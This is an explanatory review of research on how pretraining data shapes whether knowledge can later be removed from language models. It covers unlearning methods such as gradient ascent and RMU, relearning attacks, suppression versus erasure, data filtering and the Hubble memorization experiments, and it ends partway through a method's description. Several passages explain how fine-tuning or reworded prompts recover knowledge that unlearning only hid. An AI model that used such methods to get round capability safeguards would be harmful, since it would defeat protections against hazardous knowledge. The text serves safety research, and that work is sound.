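# How pretraining data affects whether a capability can later be removed from a language model

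## What it means to remove a capability, and how removal is measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusts. Most of its knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict each next token in a very large body of text.

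Pretraining text usually includes material that a developer doesn't want in the finished model, such as private details, copyrighted books and research on how viruses become more transmissible. The subject or set of facts that the developer wants the model to lack is the target domain, also called the forget set or forget domain. Everything the model should keep is retained knowledge, or the retain set. Problems tend to arise where the two are closely related, because a model without weapons-relevant virology should still be able to teach cell biology. Researchers mostly study the problem using harmless subjects as stand-ins. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses medicine as the target domain and biology as the related domain to protect, because its models were too small to show any dangerous ability worth measuring.

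### Where a developer can act

Developers can first intervene before training, when they choose the data. Data filtering removes documents or tokens about the target domain. Deduplication removes repeated or nearly repeated text. Developers can also add synthetic data, which is text that another model wrote or reworded.

During pretraining, the developer can change the training procedure as well as the text. Many developers finish pretraining on a smaller, selected dataset, a phase called annealing or midtraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens, then annealed them on another 50 billion that included extra instructional and specialist text. They filtered both datasets; otherwise, a subject filtered out of the first could have entered through the second.

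Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable product, for instance by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. This stage also includes unlearning, which is further training meant to remove a finished model's knowledge of the target domain. The last stage is release. A company can continue to screen questions and answers if it keeps the weights on its own servers, but it loses that ability if it publishes them, and it can't recall the copies. Anyone who downloads the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on text they choose.

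The reason to remove a capability after pretraining is cost. A developer who discovers a problem after pretraining and wants to fix it in the data has to pretrain again, which *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes as often prohibitively expensive for today's models. Unlearning needs only a short extra training run.

### Never learned, suppressed or erased

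If a model gives the wrong year for the founding of the World Health Organization, someone who reads only its answers cannot tell why. The year may never have appeared in the training text, later training may have erased it from the weights, or it may still be stored in the weights while later training keeps the model from giving it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use this same fact to say exactly what erasure would mean. The true year is 1948. Imagine a second world in which it was 1949, and imagine training a model and then unlearning the fact in each world. If unlearning erased the fact, the final weights would not differ in any way that depends on the year. In symbols, let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training and $U$ the unlearning procedure. Erasure means

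$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data. A model that knows roughly what the World Health Organization is can already rule out most of history.

No one can pretrain models with and without each individual fact, so researchers compare against a model that never saw the target domain, which Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) call an oracle in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. This is a useful baseline, but Bogen and colleagues stress that deleting documents removes only what those documents state, and a model can still infer a good deal from the rest. For example, a model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman might still produce something that looks like him. "Never learned" is therefore safest as a description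 of isolated facts and less reliable for skills that other subjects help to teach.

Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that may still be in its weights. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), classifies most gradient-based unlearning methods as suppression and warns that unusual prompts may bring the knowledge out again. Suppression may be enough for a chatbot behind a company's own filters, but it is a much weaker guarantee once the weights are public.

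### How unlearning methods work

Ordinary training adjusts a language model's weights to lower a number called the loss. If the model gave probability $p$ to the token that came next, the loss on that token is $-\ln p$, which is about 0.7 when $p$ is one half and about 4.6 when $p$ is one in a hundred. The training method, gradient descent, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average loss, then moves all the weights a small step in those directions.

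Unlearning usually keeps that machinery and changes the quantity it minimises. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, give the standard form, here in short notation:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The forget loss is computed on examples from the target domain, and the retain loss on examples of what the model should keep. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the retain loss counts. A large $\alpha$ keeps the model useful, but the model may forget little. Lowering $\alpha$ makes it forget more, though it may also perform worse on neighbouring subjects.

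Gradient ascent is the simplest choice of forget loss. It takes the ordinary loss on target text and flips the sign:

1. The model reads a passage from the target domain and predicts each token.
2. The procedure computes the usual loss.
3. It moves the weights in the direction that makes the loss larger, so that the correct tokens become less probable.

Because $-\ln p$ has no upper limit, training can keep increasing the loss as $p$ approaches zero. This can damage other abilities, since the same weights that predict medical text also handle grammar. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, note the method's record of damaging general ability when developers apply it to a finished model. The retain loss is meant to limit this damage. Deeb and Roger call the combination of the two losses gradient difference; setting $\alpha$ to zero gives plain gradient ascent.

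Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, works inside the network instead. As text passes through a model, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations, and hands them to the next layer. RMU interferes with that handover. It begins with a frozen copy of the original model, a chosen layer, and a random direction $u$ that stays fixed throughout. When the model reads target text, the forget loss is the squared distance between its activations at that layer and the vector $cu$, where $c$ sets the length. When it reads retained text, the retain loss is the squared distance between its activations and those of the frozen copy. Writing $h$ for the activations of the model in training and $h_0$ for those of the copy:

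$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\,\lVert h(x) - cu \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\,\lVert h(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

The later layers then receive something close to noise whenever the target subject comes up, and the answers fall apart.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the two-part loss in *The WMDP Benchmark*. An early version steered activations along a direction computed from pairs of prompts, one calling the model a novice and the other calling it an expert. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes the version that uses a random vector, which later experiments take as their baseline. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the early version cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a public test of biology knowledge that stands in for weapons-relevant knowledge, from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on a broad test of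 general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

But Li and colleagues needed to update only three layers to get this result. Such an objective can be met without removing the facts from the weights, because the forget loss reaches its minimum as soon as the activations at one layer point in the wrong direction.

### Three ways to measure what is left

The first kind of measure is the loss on held-out text, meaning passages from the target domain that the model did not train on. A higher loss suggests weaker knowledge. This measure works even for very small models, which is why experiments that train dozens of models use it. But the loss is an average, so a few tokens with very high losses could raise it while the model still predicts most of the subject well. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) point out this problem in *Beyond Data Filtering*, and so they checked the losses token by token.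 They also concede that loss may not match performance on real tasks.

Question answering is a closer measure of what a user would notice. Researchers often count a model's correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Small models score near chance on many such tests even when their training data covered the subject, so Glarou and Jaggi record the probability the model gives to the text of the right answer. Results also depend a good deal on the question format. Krishnan and colleagues found facts that a model no longer gave when answering questions but still produced when completing a sentence.

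Neither measure shows how easily fine-tuning can undo the removal. To test this, researchers use a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model to teach it knowledge it lost or never had. The relearning budget is the number of fine-tuning tokens or steps the restricted model needs to match an unrestricted one. To measure it, a researcher records the unrestricted model's loss on held-out text about the target subject, then fine-tunes the restricted model on other text about that subject until its loss on the held-out text matches.

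In a hypothetical case, a developer wants a language model that knows nothing about beekeeping. The developer trains Model A on a corpus without any beekeeping text, and trains Model B on the full corpus before using unlearning to try to remove what it learned about beekeeping.

| | Unrestricted model | Model A: filtered data | Model B: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out loss on beekeeping text | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
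| Correct answers, four choices | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Loss after 1 million tokens of fine-tuning | – | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Loss after 40 million tokens of fine-tuning | – | 2.0 | – |
| Relearning budget | – | 40 million tokens | 1 million tokens |

A and B have the same results on the first two rows. They differ by a factor of forty on fine-tuning, because A has to learn beekeeping from the new text, while B already stores the knowledge and mostly has to stop misdirecting it.

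A budget depends on how well the attacker trains. Rathi and Radford try several learning rates (the size of each training step) for every model and keep the one that lets the model catch up with the unrestricted model soonest, because a poorly tuned attack would make any safeguard look strong. A budget counted in steps also depends on how much text each step contains. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment on Wikipedia, one step contained about 260,000 tokens of target text, so a budget of 50 steps meant about 13 million tokens, but 50 steps in another experiment could mean far fewer.

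Deeb and Roger raise the more basic objection that a relearning budget means little without a comparison model. The budget can also mislead when an unlearning method works by slowing fine-tuning, because the facts may still be in the weights. They propose a test that separates recovering facts from teaching them again. They collect facts that can't be guessed from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, fine-tune the model on 628, and then ask about 157 others whose answers are not in the fine-tuning text. If accuracy on those 157 returns, the weights must have held the facts all along. In these tests, the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy for facts from pretraining. The test cannot replace a relearning budget, though, because an attacker with textbooks can use the capability whether the model recovers it or learns it again.

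### What can differ in the data

Two models that go through identical unlearning can have been pretrained on very different text. One model's text may contain a fact once and the other's ten thousand times. This repetition is distinct from variety of wording, because a hundred copies of one sentence may teach a model to recite the sentence, while a hundred paraphrases give it more ways to reach the fact. The synthetic share, which is the proportion of the text that another model wrote, tends to rise with variety because using a model is the cheap way to get paraphrases.

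When a model sees a fact matters for the design of a removal test as well as for the model itself. Many experiments fine-tune a finished model on invented facts and then try to remove them. This is convenient, but Deeb and Roger's results suggest that it can make unlearning look more robust than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Ordinary web text makes it hard to separate the effects of how often a fact appears, how varied its wording is, and when the model sees it. The capital of France, for example, appears often, in many wordings, and throughout training.

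Filtering gives only imperfect control over how much of the target domain is present in the pretraining data. If 50 of 1,000 documents concern the target, and a filter flags 60 documents of which 40 concern it, the filter misses 10 target documents and removes 20 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that concern the target, is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Its recall, the share of target documents that it flags, is 40 out of 50, or 80%.

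If the developer lowers the threshold for flagging a document, the filter flags 110 documents and catches 49 of the 50. Recall rises to 98%, but precision drops to 45%. The filter also removes 61 harmless documents, many of them probably from the neighbouring subjects the developer most wanted to protect. Shilov and colleagues cite similar figures, 44% precision at 98% recall, for O'Brien and colleagues' hazardous-biology classifier. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately leaned towards removing too much. Even so, if a corpus contained a million target documents, 98% recall would leave 20,000 of them in the training data.

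## Frequently repeated facts are harder to unlearn: invented biographies and OLMo-7B

Developers normally use the same unlearning procedure to remove someone's phone number as to remove the fact that Montreal is in Canada. Krishnan and colleagues suspected that the two should be handled differently, because facts that appear more often in pretraining would be harder to remove. Unlearning that removes rare facts might then leave common ones intact. They tested this on small models trained on text they had written themselves, then on OLMo-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with a public training corpus.

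### Ten thousand invented people

The training text consisted of biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography gives the person's birthday, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city in six sentences. The values were chosen at random from lists, except for the employer's city, which is determined by the employer. ChatGPT supplied 50 wordings for each kind of sentence. There were also 60,000 question-and-answer pairs about the same facts.

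Krishnan and colleagues put half of the people in a retained group and divided the rest about equally into a high-count group, a low-count group and a group for measuring side effects. They included ten times as many biographies for the high-count people, each restating the same facts in newly chosen wording. The high-count facts were therefore both repeated more often and worded in more ways. This matters because the way training text encodes a fact may itself affect unlearning, as *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) points out.

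Four GPT-2-style models, with 20, 50, 124 and 210 million parameters, were trained from scratch on everyone's biographies, but only on questions about the retained half. To answer questions about the other half, a model had to apply what it had learned from those questions to people it had seen only in biographies. By the end of training, the models answered about 80% of these questions correctly. They reached this accuracy sooner for high-count people than for low-count people, but accuracy was similar for the two groups when unlearning began.

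Each unlearning run targeted one attribute, such as the employer. Both losses used only questions, with the forget loss computed on questions about the target group and the retain loss on questions about the retained half. The methods tested were gradient ascent; SimNPO, which also lowers the probability of the correct answer but does so more weakly as that probability falls; and refusal training, which teaches the model to reply "I don't know".

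The model then had to answer questions about the target people and, in a separate test, continue a biography cut off just before the attribute. Krishnan and colleagues expected the completion score to be an upper limit on the question score, because a model that can't finish the sentence shouldn't be able to answer the question either.

Gradient ascent on employers in the 20-million-parameter model reduced question answering to well below 20% for both groups. On biography completion, the high-count group kept about 20 points more than the low-count group, so question answering alone would not have shown that repetition made a difference.

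This is suppression, because the employer is still in the weights and can be recovered without fine-tuning by rewriting the question as an unfinished sentence. For people outside the target group, question answering fell by about 25% and biography completion by about 10%, so here too the procedure harmed the skill of answering questions more than the facts.

Groups that start with the same accuracy could end up far apart because accuracy records only whether the right answer ranks first, not by how much. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the log-probability of the correct employer exceeds the runner-up's by 4 for a low-count person and by 8 for a high-count person. The model gets both right. If unlearning on questions also reduces this lead by 5 in biographies, the model will get the low-count person's employer wrong but still get the high-count person's right. This would fit the hypothesis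 that the model holds high-count facts more firmly, though the experiment did not measure such margins.

The frequency effect appeared at all four model sizes. Larger models lost the ability to answer the target questions but kept more of the biographies, so the gap between the two tests widened with size. A question-based test would therefore overstate removal more in larger models. Part of this trend may come from gentler unlearning in the two larger models, with less than half the learning rate used for the smaller ones and more weight on the retain loss. These settings don't affect the comparison between high-count and low-count people within a model.

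Refusal training was the exception because biography completion never fell below 98% for either group, which left almost no loss for frequency to affect. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that because the phrase "I don't know" was absent from the training text, the models could memorize it as a stock reply to certain questions without losing the facts.

### Counting facts in OLMo's training text

Invented biographies allow clean comparisons, but a tenfold difference in frequency is tiny compared with the differences in web text. Krishnan and colleagues could study a larger range with OLMo-7B because its developers published its pretraining corpus, Dolma. They used three sets of facts: capitals, book authors, and ZSRE, a benchmark of mixed questions about Wikipedia facts. For each fact, they counted how often its two halves, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each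 other in Dolma. They then sorted each set into low-, medium- and high-frequency buckets, unlearned the low or the high bucket, and used the medium one for the retain loss.

| Facts | Median count, low bucket | Median count, high bucket | Ratio | Example from the low bucket | Example from the high bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 | Aruba, Oranjestad (44,341) | China, Beijing (28 million) |
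| Book authors | 124 | 21,362 | 172 | *Deliver Us From Evil*, David Baldacci (125) | *Twilight*, Stephenie Meyer (209,420) |
| ZSRE | 226 | 185,913 | 823 | Tian Tan Buddha, bronze (239) | Canada, North America (6.7 million) |

"Low" is relative, since the typical low-count capital appears more often than the typical fact in ZSRE's medium bucket, where the median count is about 1,940. The experiment therefore compares rarer facts with more common ones of the same kind, and does not identify a count above which unlearning stops working.

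After unlearning, OLMo answered reworded versions of the target questions. It also judged whether the correct answer to each question was true or false, scored by the probabilities it gave those two words. For the same loss in the model's other abilities, scores on the reworded questions generally fell less for facts in the high-count buckets than for those in the low-count ones. Where scores for high-count facts did fall, the true-or-false score stayed at 99% or above, so the model still recognised facts it had stopped producing.

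This time, frequently repeated facts were harder to unlearn with refusal training. This may be because OLMo had already been instruction-tuned and might have seen refusals in that training, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The effect was least consistent for books, the set with the smallest frequency ratio between buckets. For books, it appeared in the generated answers with gradient ascent and in the true-or-false scores with refusal training.

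The counts only roughly measure how often a fact appears in the pretraining data. *Othello* sits in the low bucket because its full title, *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice*, occurs near Shakespeare's name only 128 times, although Dolma must contain far more text that names him as the author. Such errors put well-known facts among the rare ones, which would tend to hide a frequency effect rather than create one. Neither experiment includes a relearning attack, which is a bigger gap in the evidence. The experiments show that more knowledge of common facts remains after unlearning, but not how much retraining it would take to recover the rest.

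### Evidence that memorized examples are easier to remove

Some other results seem to contradict this. In an early study, *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) trained a 220-million-parameter model to translate between English and German. They added sets of 512 sentence pairs that the model saw once, 10 times or 100 times, then applied gradient ascent to one set at a time, without a retain loss. They measured exposure, which compares an example's probability after unlearning with its probability under a model that never trained on it. Exposure is zero when the two match and negative when unlearning has gone too far, making the example less probable than if the model had never seen it.

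As expected, sentences repeated more often started with higher exposure. But among sentences that were hard to predict, the repeated ones had a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality. Baluta and colleagues explain that unlearning didn't push the exposure of these repeated sentences below zero.

That explanation resolves much of the conflict. A sentence seen once starts with almost no memorization, so a fixed run of 16 steps easily overshoots and does needless damage, while a sentence seen 100 times starts with more to remove. Repetition can therefore improve the trade-off at a given number of steps, even if complete removal takes more steps. The evidence is weak, though, because the same paper describes unlearning more memorized examples as more damaging to overall performance.

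A more general challenge comes from Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, who derive conditions under which unlearning can move a trained network at all. Let $w$ be the distance and direction of the weights from the point where training ended. Close to that point, the gradient of the loss on example $i$ is approximately $H_i w$, where the matrix $H_i$ describes how the loss curves. Descent on retained examples combined with ascent on forgotten ones gives the update

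$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\left[(1-\beta)\,\bar H_R\, w_k - \beta\,\bar H_F\, w_k\right],$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\beta$ is the weight on forgetting, and $\bar H_R$ and $\bar H_F$ are average curvatures over small batches of retained and forgotten examples. If $w$ stays small, the model remains where it was and unlearning fails. If $w$ grows, the model escapes.

The outcome of unlearning depends on coherence, Chang and Khanna's term for the degree to which different examples curve the loss in the same directions. When the retained and forgotten examples are highly coherent, descent on the retained examples cancels ascent on the forgotten ones, and the weights hardly move. The curvature needed for the weights to escape rises in proportion to coherence.

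To connect this with memorization, they analyse a small network trained on examples that each contain a signal $\mu$, common to all of them up to its sign, and a random noise vector of dimension $d$ and standard deviation $s$. The ratio of signal to noise is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{s\sqrt{d}}.$$

When the ratio is low, the network fits the training set by memorizing each example's noise. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the examples share little curvature and coherence is low. This makes it easy for the network to move away from its old solution, so the more it memorizes, the more easily it forgets.

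The mathematical support for that slogan is weaker than it sounds. The theorem gives upper limits on coherence for very low and very high signal, and the two limits differ by at most a factor of two. Comparing these limits also can't prove which coherence is larger, because each actual value may be well below its limit.

Chang and Khanna also tested an image classifier, adding three levels of noise to its training pictures and then making it unlearn a tenth of them. After 450 steps, the average loss on the forgotten pictures was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6, in order of increasing noise. The spreads were about 2.3, 1.3 and 1.8, so only the noisiest setting clearly differs from the others. For this test, they report loss only on the forgotten pictures, which would also rise if the classifier had become worse on all pictures.

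### A memorized string or a widely stated fact?

Chang and Khanna use "memorization" to mean fitting details that belong to one example, such as a phone number that appears on a single page. The capital of China is stated in all sorts of documents, so it is much closer to the common signal that their theory predicts will resist unlearning. On this reading, the theory agrees with Krishnan and colleagues, and the apparent contradiction comes from using "memorization" in two senses.

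A single string repeated a hundred times fits neither description well, because its copies align perfectly with one another but may have little in common with the rest of the corpus. Chang and Khanna acknowledge that word-for-word memorization in language models may involve other mechanisms.

Results for such strings are also mixed. Krishnan and colleagues cite Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), who found that verbatim memorization made unlearning harder in GPT-Neo, a family of open language models. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scrub It Out!*, found no steady trend when they removed passwords, e-mail addresses and similar secrets from CodeParrot, a model trained on public code. They grouped the samples by number of duplicates in the training data. The model's programming ability held up best after they removed samples with 5 to 9 duplicates or with 50 or more, and declined more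 for those in between.

Chu and colleagues suggest that removing rare or heavily duplicated secrets does the model little harm because the rare ones are outliers which little else depends on, and the heavily duplicated ones cause overfitting. Both explanations are guesses after the fact, and each group contained only 16 samples per run. The result is also about how much removal harms the model's other abilities, so removing a heavily duplicated password could take more steps and still do little harm to the model's programming.

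The results for exact copies therefore still conflict. The studies use different methods and models and measure different outcomes (remaining knowledge, unlearning speed or collateral damage), so their different results can't be attributed to repetition alone. A fair comparison would apply one unlearning method to a string copied many times and to a fact restated in as many wordings, then measure both remaining knowledge and collateral damage. The Hubble models provide controlled duplicate counts because their developers inserted passages into the training data a known number of times.

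Frequency doesn't explain all the variation between facts. In *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that most work looks to the data to explain why some facts are harder to unlearn and ignores the model. They trace a fact's circuit, the set of internal connections that produces the answer, and score the fact by whether its circuit is more similar to those of easy or hard reference examples. Their main test used TOFU, a benchmark of invented author profiles.

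Using facts with high difficulty scores as the forget set reduced unlearning success by 14.1 points on average compared with the benchmark's usual set, while using facts with low scores raised it by 3.3 points. The hard facts relied more on connections in the model's later layers. However, choosing the reference examples for the score requires a trial run of unlearning, so the score partly extends known outcomes to new facts. It also correlates only weakly (−0.27) with a rival difficulty score, which suggests that researchers have not agreed on what difficulty means for a single fact.

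### Common facts are also connected facts

The capital of France is common in web text, and it is also connected to many other facts. Articles about the French parliament, the Louvre and the 1900 Olympics all give a model some reason to associate France with Paris. OLMo's high-count facts probably differ from its low-count facts in these connections as much as in raw frequency, and co-occurrence counts can't separate the two. The invented biographies largely isolate frequency, because a person's university has no bearing on their birthday. They are therefore better evidence that repetition itself matters, even though those experiments used far smaller models.

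Knowledge can also survive removal through its connections to other facts. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter model on artificial facts in which two properties of each subject always matched, so either could be inferred from the other. They then fine-tuned the model to give the same uninformative answer whenever a prompt asked for the first property. When they updated all the weights, the second property survived almost intact, so the first could still be inferred from it.

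In another version, the training text contained statements like "Mary works at Acme", "Acme is in Springfield" and "Mary lives in Springfield". Changing Mary's employer had practically no effect on the model's answer about where she lives. An unlearning request that lists only the obvious statement of a fact may leave the model with other ways to produce it, and *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that interconnected data makes it hard to choose what to unlearn.

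Unlearning also does more damage when the target is connected to other things the model has learned. Baluta and colleagues compared ordinary sentence pairs with random strings of ten characters that the translation model had seen equally often. Unlearning the random strings barely affected translation, although one pass didn't fully remove them. The ordinary sentences were unlearned quickly, but translation quality fell because similar training sentences also became less probable. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that damage spreads in a comparable way in large language models, with the most damage to the target facts, less to other facts in the same subject, and some even to facts in distant subjects. Repeated text may also become entangled with general language ability, which is one reason to confine unwanted knowledge to separate parameters during training.

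Facts added by fine-tuning tend to have fewer of these ties. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that fine-tuned knowledge collapsed much faster under unlearning than knowledge from pretraining in models that handle both images and text, and describes the fine-tuned facts as relatively isolated. That isolation may help explain why tests on invented facts can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.

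The biography experiment varies how often facts with few connections are repeated, while Iofinova and Alistarh vary the connections but not the repetition. Repetition and connections usually increase together in web text, and neither experiment measures their combined effect.

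## Text inserted a known number of times: the Hubble models

Web text contains a lot of repetition. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found a garbled 61-word sentence about wedding designs that occurs 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. C4's creators had already removed duplicate paragraphs, so Lee, Ippolito and colleagues built two stricter tools. One deletes extra copies of any run of 50 or more tokens, and the other removes documents that are nearly identical to others, such as travel pages that differ only in city names.

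They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version of the corpus and had each model write 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the original C4, a model copied 1.926% of its tokens from the training data in runs of 50 or more. Removing near-duplicate documents cut that figure to 0.189%, and removing repeated runs cut it to 0.138%. Neither change made the models generally worse at predicting other text.

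Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a more direct test in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They gave a model the start of a passage from its training data and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly. The share of passages that a model could complete rose with the logarithm of the number of copies, and with model size and prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to that share.

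Carlini and colleagues ran this test on Lee and colleagues' models and found that deduplication helped only with less-repeated text. For passages repeated fewer than 35 times in C4, removing repeated runs of text cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2%. Beyond about 100 repeats it made no difference, and passages with at least 408 repeats were the easiest to extract. Carlini and colleagues suspect that the tools missed many near-copies, because any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text has to be imperfect. Deduplication would then be least reliable for the text that models memorize best.

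Both studies relied on text that was already repeated in the training data, which makes it hard to tell whether repetition itself caused the memorization. In T5, another family of models, Carlini and colleagues found that passages with 138 to 158 copies were memorized more often than passages with 159 to 196. The passages with fewer copies were mostly blank space, which is easy to predict however often a model has seen it.

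### Assigning the copies at random

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) got around this problem by choosing at random how many times a model would see each text. Their eight main models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained a standard model on English web text and a perturbed model on the same text with extra documents inserted.

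The extra documents include passages from books and recent Wikipedia articles, invented biographies, court records, chat logs and questions from well-known benchmarks. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for the smaller sets. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the insertions, so that the number of copies of each text matched the number assigned. The insertions totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one.

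A text that appears 256 times on the open web probably differs in many other ways from one that appears once. It may be shorter or more formulaic, or more pages may discuss it. In Hubble, the number of copies of each biography was set at random, so the groups differ on average only in that number, and any large difference in memorization must come from it. The zero-copy group shows what a model can guess without having seen the text.

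One of the Hubble tests shows both the effect of copies and whether the lottery worked. It compares a model's loss on biographies in its training data with its loss on biographies from the zero-copy group. The score is the probability that a random biography from the training data has a lower loss than a random zero-copy one, so 0.5 means that loss doesn't distinguish the two groups. All three models below were trained on 500 billion tokens.

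| Copies inserted | 8B perturbed | 1B perturbed | 8B standard (saw none) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.506 | 0.489 |
| 4 | 0.652 | 0.557 | 0.499 |
| 16 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| 64 | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.486 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.516 |

The standard model's scores stay close to 0.5 at every level, as expected if the groups were equally predictable to begin with. In the perturbed models, the test can barely detect a single copy. The larger model memorizes from far fewer copies, and 16 copies raise its score nearly as much as 64 raise the smaller model's.

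Random assignment works only if training on one item doesn't help the model answer another. ELLie, a small language test, failed this condition because many of its items share their first sentence. Random assignment had put these similar items in different groups, so the perturbed models got more than half of the zero-copy items right, while the standard models got almost none. Wei and colleagues therefore ruled the test out for measuring the effect of copies. To check for interference between kinds of insertion, they trained three 1B models with only one kind each (copyright, privacy or benchmark questions), and these behaved like the model trained with all three.

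The amount a model seems to have memorized also depends heavily on the prompt. After training on 100 billion tokens that included 16 copies of a biography, the 8B model could almost always pick out a personal detail if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. Wei and colleagues therefore describe all their scores as lower bounds. An evaluator who tried only the name could easily conclude that the model had not memorized a fact when it had.

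### Larger corpora and earlier placement

Both corpora contained the same insertions, so a text with 256 copies appeared about once every 390 million tokens in the smaller corpus and once every 2 billion in the larger. The 8B model trained on the larger corpus memorized less at the same number of copies on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution and recommend it alongside deduplication.

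The Hubble paper concludes that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. The experiment supports the slightly weaker claim that the number of copies alone isn't enough to predict memorization. The main comparison holds that number fixed and doesn't test whether equal rates lead to equal memorization. The model with the larger corpus also went through about five times as many updates (238,500 against 48,000), which gave later text more opportunity to overwrite what the model had learned.

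Dilution may also be harder to achieve in practice. Wei and colleagues could add 400 billion tokens without adding more copies of the inserted text, but a developer who extends a web crawl will probably collect more copies of a popular song lyric, so the lyric's share of the corpus may hardly change.

Memorization also depended on when the copies appeared in training. Wei and colleagues trained six more 1B models on 100 billion tokens, confining all the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. When the copies came only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, even though they were four times as dense as usual. A model given the copies only in the last quarter memorized more than one given them throughout. Checkpoints saved during training show that memorization of the 256-copy texts rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked at the last one and then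 decayed.

This forgetting may not amount to unlearning. Wei and colleagues did not run a relearning attack on these models, and a model that saw a text early might still relearn it faster than one that never saw it. All six models were also small, and *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) found that larger models tend to forget less during training. The learning rate may also have contributed to the forgetting, because it fell tenfold over each run, so most of the large updates came after the text from the first quarter.

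Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. A developer who can identify the text could leave it out, so the advice mainly suits material that is useful to learn from but that the model shouldn't recite, such as copyrighted books. The result also suggests care with annealing data, because unwanted text is most likely to be memorized when it appears in the last phase of pretraining.

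### Unlearning biographies and book passages

The same insertions make a demanding test of unlearning. Wei and colleagues used the 8B perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. They divided the invented biographies in its training data into three sets, and did the same with the passages from little-read books.

| Set | Copies in pretraining | Ideal result after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearn | 256 | Falls to the standard model's level |
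| Keep | 256 | Stays at the perturbed model's level |
| Unseen | 0 | Stays at the perturbed model's level |

The Keep set is hard to preserve because its texts are of the same kind as the targets and the model has seen them equally often. The Unseen set tests for subtler damage. The perturbed model predicts even new biographies better than the standard model does, because it has learned how such biographies are typically written, and a precise method would preserve that skill.

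The researchers tried RMU and two other methods, each with a range of settings. Like RMU, Representation Rerouting works on activations, but it trains the model so that they no longer point in their original direction. SatImp instead changes the model's outputs, using a forget loss that gives some tokens more weight than others. All three methods used ordinary Wikipedia text for the retain loss.

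None of the methods reached the ideal result. Each moved the model towards the standard model on all three sets, removing the targets but also much of the model's knowledge of the Keep texts and some of its skill with unseen texts. SatImp came closest, with more of its settings near the ideal. Using the Keep set itself as the retain data did not change the general pattern, which suggests that the choice of retain data was not the main problem.

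A later method does much better on one part of this test. Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, start from the observation that most tokens in a memorized passage are ordinary. In "Dora was born in Phoenix", only the last word gives much away. Their method has four steps:

1. The original model reads the target text and gives a probability to each token.
2. The procedure selects the tokens with the lowest probabilities, by default half of them. These are mostly names, dates and other specific details.
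3. At each selected position, it deletes the correct token from the model's predictions and rescales the rest. At all other positions it leaves the predictions as they were.
4. It trains the model to match these edited predictions.

Writing $q_t$ for the edited predictions at position $t$ and $p_t$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t),$$

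where KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The unselected tokens do the work of a retain set. Unlike gradient ascent, the loss also has a minimum, so training has somewhere to stop.

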